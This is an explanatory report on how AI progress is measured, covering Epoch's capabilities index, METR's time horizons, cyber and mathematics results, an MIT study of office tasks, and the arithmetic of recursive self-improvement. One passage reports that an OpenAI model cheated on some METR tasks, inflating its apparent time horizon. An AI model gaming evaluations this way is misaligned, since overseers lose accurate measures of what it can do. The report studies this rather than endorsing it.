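Analysts could forecast the price of solar power by extending a trend because they had decades of prices in a single unit. AI has no such unit, but two composite measures cover several years of models. These are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and METR's time horizon. On both, the best models have improved fairly steadily since 2023, with the pace of improvement rising to roughly two to three times its earlier rate around the end of 2024. Individual releases have since been a few months ahead of the trend. Some abilities have changed far more abruptly than either measure has.

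### How the two measures are built

A single test can't track AI progress for long. The models of 2023 would have scored almost nothing on questions hard enough for those of 2026, and the newest models get nearly full marks on many older tests. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, linking them through the models that took more than one. The method comes from educational testing, and Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply success depends on ability. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Epoch fits θ, a and b to all the recorded results at once.

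The ECI's scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. In a statistical model of this kind, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor anywhere on the scale, though the factor differs between questions. The index can therefore rise in a straight line while the score on each test rises slowly from zero, then steeply, and then levels off near the top.

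The ECI covers only what its benchmarks test, and its scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch also keeps adding benchmarks to the index, including seven it announced in July in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so scores published months apart may not be strictly comparable.

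*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of AI ability based on how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. Each AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits the curve p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) to the model's results, where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

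A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some 12-hour tasks and reliably fail others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

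METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. The people METR times are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours of work for a freelancer than for an employee who knows the code. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

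### Current values and trends

The table gives both measures for five leading models. The first four time horizons come from the newsletter Understanding AI, and the last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
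| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | late 2026 | 169 | about a working week |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the ECI record, with a score of 174 in November 2026. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

The time horizon's doubling time has shortened. METR's original estimate was seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) put it at 131 days for models released since 2023, or nearly sevenfold growth a year. By November, according to Faisal, it was about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January revision, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The essay's argument was that developers were rapidly raising their spending on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful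 attempts, and couldn't keep doing so for long once it made up a sizable share of their computing costs. Growth had not slowed by November.

Estimates of the longest horizons are very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until the autumn took people 16 hours or more. METR warned that estimates above that length were unreliable. It couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those attempts and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) found that one correction to its statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. In November METR added much longer tasks. The full title of its update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant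 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times, including the times of people who tried a task and failed. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. For the period since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's older task set and 131 days on the newer one.

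Equal percentage increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal advances. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes people, whereas METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 was within that easier range. Later gains were harder to make, which suggests that the time horizon understates how much progress has sped up since.

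### Eight curves and a change of slope

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | Formula for the measure at time t | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
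| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | two separate straight lines | can step up once and change slope |
| Broken line | straight, with at most one bend | can change at a date the data select |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises as a power of time |
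| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

Of these curves, the hyperbola is closest to the vertical gradient that some people expect from AGI. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line represents exponential growth, and an exponential curve represents a growth rate that itself grows exponentially.

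A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, measured the error on models released in the next six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated this. Because a burst of small releases can look like faster progress, Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only record-setting models and another that used the best score available on each day. It also removed observations to see whether a different curve would then perform best.

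Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictor was the pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On any one measure, several accelerating curves did about as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. It does not particularly support the hyperbola. METR had earlier found that an exponential fit its own time-horizon measure between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

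The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused their training on these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

Reasoning models may not account for all of the improvement. In the same few months, developers also began using much more computing power for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning. These changes came too close together for Epoch to separate their effects.

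In September 2026 Epoch updated the ECI estimate. The record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The new trend line starts 4.7 points above the old one, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The old line would have reached Fable 5.2's score of 174 in about early 2031, so by November 2026 AI was more than four years ahead of its former trend. Most of that lead came from two years of steady progress at the new rate rather than from the initial jump.

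### The strongest candidates for a jump

To pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, a model would have to jump about 140 points on the ECI. The gap between Fable 5.2 and LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, is only 78 points. Months are a more useful unit for AI, so the table shows how many months ahead of its earlier trend each candidate was.

| Model | Measure | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
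| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Time horizon | about 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's version of the ECI | about 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exploiting software flaws | about 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | ECI | about 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, late 2026 | Time horizon without written reasoning | about 36 |

Opus 4.6 raised the longest measured time horizon from about 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the new figure. That range includes both no jump at all and a model over a year ahead of the trend.

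Mythos Preview attracted more attention, partly because Anthropic considered it too good at hacking for general release. In the model's system card, a technical report published alongside it, Anthropic scored its own models on a version of the ECI that includes internal tests. The chart shows a rise of roughly 8 points in the two months after Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The estimated speedup depends heavily on where the faster trend is assumed to begin. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before if the trend begins at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it begins one model later.

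Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* pointed out that a single model should barely move the estimated trend. Anthropic had been lagging on the index and may only have caught up. It may also have used an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Developers can't keep enlarging their runs at that pace indefinitely. The next results supported these explanations. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the company's earlier trend. Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released to the public in June, scored only half a point above Epoch's trend line.

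Fable 5's score may be a little low, because its safeguards blocked some test questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model handed about 8% of the tasks in one index to the weaker Opus 4.8. Still, if Mythos Preview had earned Fable 5's score in April, it would have been about two and a half months ahead of Epoch's trend line. The evidence for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of trend, but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear.

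Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra's ECI record by five points, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year. It was six points, or about five months, ahead of Epoch's trend line, at the top of the 90% range that Epoch had projected for that week. By 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it.

The ECI record was less smooth in its early years. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, while a version of its predecessor GPT-3.5 released that June scored 113. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no model since has led for much longer than three months. This fits Christiano's expectation that progress becomes smoother as more people and money enter a field.

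The rate of progress may be rising again. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose at about 28 points a year, twice the earlier rate. But no model had beaten Fable 5 by the end of August, so this calculation runs from the start of a plateau to a new record. Evaluators with access to company data examined the same question in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods.

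Including other companies' models lowers METR's figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the gap may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Progress across the industry has probably accelerated since late 2025, but a doubling of the pace is well supported only for Anthropic's scores on well-defined tasks.

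GPT-6 Astra made by far the largest jump in the table. Models can manage only much shorter tasks when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. An earlier project, Think Fast, used data from 2019 to April 2026 to project that the length of task they can manage this way, the no-CoT time horizon, would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. Even the bottom of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the level projected for 2028.

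Astra solved nearly all the available tasks, so the size of its lead is a rough estimate. Its biggest gains came on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of references. The newsletter Latent Space describes Astra as "lightly looped", a term for models that run information through some of the same layers more than once. Looping would allow more sequential steps before each word of the answer, and such a design change could plausibly cause a real break in trend.

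### What a smooth index can hide

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes the hardest network, which the testers had secured and built without a deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never broke into it. Both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model.

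GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 8 points apart on the ECI, or about seven months of progress. An attack requires many steps in sequence, so steady improvement can look like a jump here too. The earlier results were all complete failures, so there is no trend line from which to measure how far ahead this result is. The conditions also favored the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

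The same two models have much closer scores on other work. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about half as long per task.

Fable 5's release in June raised the ECI record by less than a point, or about three weeks of progress. But Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the model scored 65.5% on a test of practical software engineering, compared with 45.3% for the runner-up. Mercor had never recorded a larger gain between consecutive leading models. An average over many benchmarks can stay on trend through a jump like this if progress on other benchmarks is slow at the time.

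AI's effects outside the laboratory can be even more abrupt. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, over three and a half times the highest monthly total before Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to the model so that they could fix their software. The spike therefore reflects an organised search as well as a better tool.

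### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

In mathematics, AI systems' test scores rose quickly over about two years, and then a series of famous problems were solved within three months. In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished problems with answers that a computer can check. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems. A year later, AFP reported that two Chinese companies' systems had earned full marks, as had only 7 of the 666 human contestants.

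By September 2026 the best FrontierMath score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch's mathematics index, which includes FrontierMath, was one of the three measures that the pair of straight lines predicted best in April.

There is no earlier trend to compare the results that followed with. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, as Terence Tao described on his blog, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) covers OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture,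 which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. Later in October OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium problem.

An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, also appeared in November. In the same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP question had been open since the late 1970s. On 2 December, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample found by an internal model.

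The number of famous problems solved by AI has risen as suddenly as anything in the history of technology. But this count exaggerates the change in the models because, like exact-match scoring, it gives no credit for coming close. FrontierMath couldn't measure the last part of the models' improvement, because a model that already scores 94% has almost no room to raise its score.

Developers also put far more effort into each problem. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, which equals about a century of continuous work by one agent. Some of the suddenness therefore came from the decision to put that much work into a single question. The change was still real for mathematicians, and nobody could have predicted its date from the ECI.

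### Work that is hard to check

Software can test code and check mathematical proofs, so developers can use reinforcement learning on enormous numbers of attempts without a person marking any of them. Most other work lacks this advantage. The three measures that sped up in Epoch's study focus heavily on code and mathematics, and Epoch warned that other kinds of work may not have seen the same acceleration.

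METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

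Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

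These tests measure how well models do such work but provide little evidence of how fast they are improving. Neither METR nor Epoch has years of comparable scores for it, and a standard that every model fails can't show whether models are getting closer to meeting it. Gains in code and mathematics may be carrying over to this work slowly, or quickly from a low starting point.

Epoch's EBR-bench tests directly for improvement by having models play a complex board game repeatedly. The results show little sign that they learn from experience. Training also may not transfer easily, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to judge output. Where no program can do this, developers would have to use people, who are slow and expensive, or other models, but the models in Hong's study preferred their own output to better human work.

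## Whether AI masters tasks one kind at a time or improves on all at once

Code and mathematics are a small part of what people do at work, and tests of other kinds of work are too new to show a trend. The broadest evidence on ordinary office tasks comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech. Experienced workers from nearly every part of the American economy judged AI models' answers to tasks from their own occupations.

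AI progress could follow either of two patterns. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow group of tasks, then do the same with slightly longer ones. In a "rising tide", success rates rise gradually on short and long tasks together. The people affected would have little warning of a wave but could see a tide coming for years. One study that looked for both patterns found little evidence of waves.

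### How the workers judged the answers

The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. The team used GPT-4 to narrow its 18,786 tasks to the 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then turned these into scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the information needed for an answer. For each scenario, five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of at most 700 words.

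The raters were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that a scenario was realistic, estimated how long the task would take a person, and scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to what a manager would think of it. Nobody told them that AI had written the answers. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, though it is only minimally sufficient. An 8 matches the work of an average employee, and a 9 exceeds it. The team replaced about 43% of its initial data because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates or contradictory ratings.

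The July 2026 revision covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations, over three times as many evaluations as the first version in March. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the leading models succeeded about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If that trend holds, they will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most tasks in the study by 2030, depending on the task's length.

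Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length, and by similar amounts in most of the 22 job families. This is the main evidence that AI improves on all kinds of tasks at once. Larger models, by contrast, did much better than small ones on short tasks but only modestly better on long ones.

### What the slope measures

Mertens and colleagues used the same kind of S-shaped curve as METR. In their model, the chance p that an answer is acceptable is σ(α + β log₁₀ T), where T is the time the task takes a person, α sets the overall level of success and σ is the logistic function. The success-duration slope, β, is the change in the log-odds of success when a task becomes ten times as long. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so a 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405.

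In the first version of the study, Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.31, meaning that a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.31 when tasks are ten times as long. A model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length (log-odds of 0.405) would therefore succeed at 52% of tasks ten times as long (log-odds of 0.095). They also fitted the curve to METR's data and found a slope of −1.08, which would lower the success rate from 60% to 34% (log-odds of −0.675).

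| Slope | Success at the original length | 10 times as long | 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, July version (−0.27) | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| MIT, March version (−0.31) | 60% | 52% | 45% |
| METR's data (−1.08) | 60% | 34% | 15% |
| Independent errors, never corrected | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |

The last row extends the earlier example of a 20-step task. If errors occur independently and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing a task ten times as long is 0.6¹⁰. Even METR's slope of −1.08 is gentler than this would imply, but it seems to come from a single curve fitted to the results of many models. Mixing weak and strong models flattens such a curve, so the slope for any single model METR tested is probably steeper.

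One possible interpretation of the slope assumes that a task of length T contains N₀T^γ critical steps, where γ sets how quickly the steps multiply as tasks get longer. The number of steps a model completes before its first fatal error varies between attempts. If s measures that variation on a logarithmic scale, the slope is −γ/s. Success therefore falls steeply when longer tasks contain much longer chains of dependent steps, and gently when the extra hours mostly add separate pieces. For example, a long training manual can still be useful if its second chapter is poor, but a program with one broken component may not run at all.

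### Why a short doubling time can mean slow progress

The March version reported that the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months. That is faster than METR's doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023, and it seems to suggest that progress comes in waves. But what this means for a worker also depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

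If the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate doubles every 3.8 months, it grows about ninefold in a year. The same improvement raises the success rate on tasks of a fixed length by seven percentage points, from 60% to 67%. A year contains 3.16 doublings, which multiply task length by 10 to the power 0.95. Each tenfold increase in length is worth 0.31 in log-odds, so the yearly gain at a fixed length is 0.95 × 0.31, or about 0.3. This raises the log-odds of success from 0.405 to 0.70.

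The table repeats this calculation for the July version, using the study's slope for leading models alone, and for METR's data. The last column shows how long success on a task of fixed length would take to rise from 10% to 90% at each rate.

| Data | Doubling time | Yearly growth in task length | Yearly gain in log-odds | 60% becomes, after a year | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, March version | 3.8 months | 9 times | 0.29 | 67% | 15 years |
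| MIT, July version | 2.7 months | 22 times | 0.41 | 69% | 11 years |
| METR, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7 times | 0.91 | 79% | 5 years |

METR's tasks have the longest doubling time in the table but also the fastest gain in success. When the curve of success against task length is nearly flat, a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 60%. If the curve were perfectly flat, any improvement would make the doubling time zero. Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

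In the table, METR's supposed wave also takes about five years. That is a short time in which to retrain a profession, but it is not a sudden jump. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* similarly describes METR's finding as a rise from almost no success to almost complete success in just a few years.

### How far to trust the flat slope

A score of 7 is a low standard. *Rising Tides*, an AI-assisted blog critique of the March version, argues that a minimally sufficient legal brief or engineering calculation is no use if someone must verify every part of it, because checking it cancels the time saved. That is a good reason to distrust the 60% success rate as a measure of usefulness, but the low standard doesn't explain the slope, which is slightly flatter at the two stricter standards (−0.26 and −0.21) than at the minimal one.

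Under stricter quality standards, AI progress looks faster by one measure and slower by another. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 1.6 months for superior work, which they describe as faster than at lower standards. But the failure rate for superior work takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for minimally sufficient work. An employer who needs excellent results would notice the slower fall in failures more than the increase in task length.

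The raters' time estimates are a more serious weakness. Random errors in them would put some short tasks among the long ones and flatten the slope. To test this, Mertens and colleagues assumed that METR's slope was the true one and added increasingly large errors to the durations. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. It also made almost no difference whether raters gave their estimates before or after seeing the answers.

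The simulation covers random errors, but there may also be a systematic one. Someone might estimate that designing a leadership programme takes a week, which is true of the whole job, but then grade only a 700-word outline. *Rising Tides* calls a one-week estimate for such a programme much too generous, and suggests that raters may also mark long tasks more leniently. If the scenario contains only a small part of a long job, models will score nearly as well on long jobs as on short ones, whatever their real limits.

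The study's format has the same effect. Each scenario supplied every necessary fact, and the models didn't have to open files, operate software or ask a colleague questions, tasks that take up much of the time in a long project. In announcing the study, MIT FutureTech acknowledged findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, where clients expect finished work.

A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in individual tasks. If AI went from failing to succeeding at each task within a single month, but those months were scattered over ten years and unrelated to the tasks' length, the average would rise gradually even though each worker would experience sudden changes. The study has only about nine evaluations per task, spread across different models, so it can't rule this out. It does provide good evidence against sudden gains that move from short written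 tasks to long ones, and some evidence against sudden gains across whole job families.

One apparent exception disappeared with more data. In March, personal care and service had a slope of −0.93, close to METR's, based on 485 evaluations. In July, with 1,770 evaluations, the slope was −0.39, which was still the steepest of the 22 job families but no longer looked like a wave. In about half of the families, the July data show no statistically significant effect of task length.

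AI can still improve quickly when it improves on all tasks at once. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, Mertens says that because the change is gradual "there is a window to adapt". But a worker who moves from one text-based task to another to stay ahead of AI would find success rates rising there too. At the July rate, going from 60% success to 99% takes about ten years, which fits the study's estimate that models could reach nearly perfect success at the average worker's standard by 2035.

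Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as they have. The projections are an upper bound only if progress doesn't speed up. The newest models in the study date from August 2025. The ECI record has since risen by about 19 points a year, faster than Epoch's trend, but the study can't show whether success at office tasks sped up too.

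### Benchmark horizons and real work

The MIT study tests whether models can write acceptable answers, and METR tests whether they can complete software projects, but neither measures what happens when employees give AI their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do with such work.

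Naam compared benchmark and workplace time horizons at 80% success. He converted models' ECI scores into equivalent METR horizons, which were 33 times as long as the horizon for work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. When he used the horizons in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and 114. He also estimated that the best models on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

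The Google comparison is based on Naam's reading of the Gemini 4 Argon model card. For OpenAI, Naam relied on the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the report's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help, which allow a rough check.

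| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

None of these rates is close to 80%, so the 80% horizon must be well below two hours. If we represent each band by its geometric midpoint, a logistic curve through the two October figures reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. That is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, so his figure for OpenAI looks sound, although two points can't determine a curve very precisely.

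The gap is still large at 50% success, but smaller than 33 times. The October curve reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours. METR's 50% horizon was about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, and about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark horizon is therefore about 5 times OpenAI's workplace horizon if Sol is the right comparison, and about 18 times if Astra is.

Naam adds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The two bands also suggest slow growth, from an estimated 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Over the same seven months, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is fairly close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. On these estimates, agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

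OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, describes agents taking on increasingly complex work. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. If they give agents harder tasks as models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than ability does.

Real work may be harder than a benchmark for several reasons. Naam points out that tests a program can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* observes that METR's tasks tend to need no extra context, unlike most real software work. It also argues that demanding higher reliability can shrink a one-hour time horizon more than tenfold.

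In an addendum to the post, Naam responds to three criticisms, including that the ECI may be the wrong starting point and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The first has some force, because the benchmark horizons in the comparison were converted rather than measured directly, and METR's own longest estimates are uncertain. The second has some support from Hong's test on Epoch's own work, where Claude Fable 5.2 did clearly better than GPT-6.2 Astra despite a similar ECI score. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison with its models.

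The remaining criticism, which matters most for the size of the gap, is that some of the work people hand to an agent can't be done by anyone, perhaps because the request is confused or a file is missing. If a fifth of tasks were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Removing that fifth from OpenAI's October figures would raise the estimated 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 and cut the gap from 33 to about 12. The true share of impossible tasks is unknown, but it affects an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon.

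OpenAI's figures also bear on whether AI progress comes in waves or tides. The two bands imply a slope of about −2.3 in March and −1.5 in October, much closer to METR's than to MIT's. The main reason for the difference from MIT is probably the format of the tasks. The MIT models wrote a page of text for a person to read, while METR's and OpenAI's agents had to complete a job in software, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Subject matter can't be the main reason, because computer and mathematical tasks in the MIT study have a slope of only −0.29.

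Success also varies by kind of task. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A researcher who mostly monitors training runs could already delegate most of that work, while a colleague who mostly writes such code could delegate little. Improvement on all tasks at once therefore better describes short written tasks, while long jobs for agents look more like mastery of one kind at a time. If the pace of March to October continued, success on OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours would rise from 10% to 90% in about two years.

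## Whether AI that does AI research would make progress much steeper

Agents at OpenAI already complete some of the research tasks that its staff give them. If AI came to do all of the research, each generation of models could build a better successor, which would then do the same work faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason to doubt that AI progress will stay gradual. Nearly all past progress came from human researchers, whose numbers and abilities change slowly, while an AI workforce could grow and improve every month.

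I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in the 1960s. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better ones. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

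Good's conclusion needs more premises than he stated. AI must be able to do the research, but more research must also keep yielding proportionate gains, and progress must not be held back by anything else, such as a shortage of computing power.

### The arithmetic of an explosion

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the quality of the software lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Quality then doubles each time total research grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one, but AI does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

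The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 511 years | ever slower |
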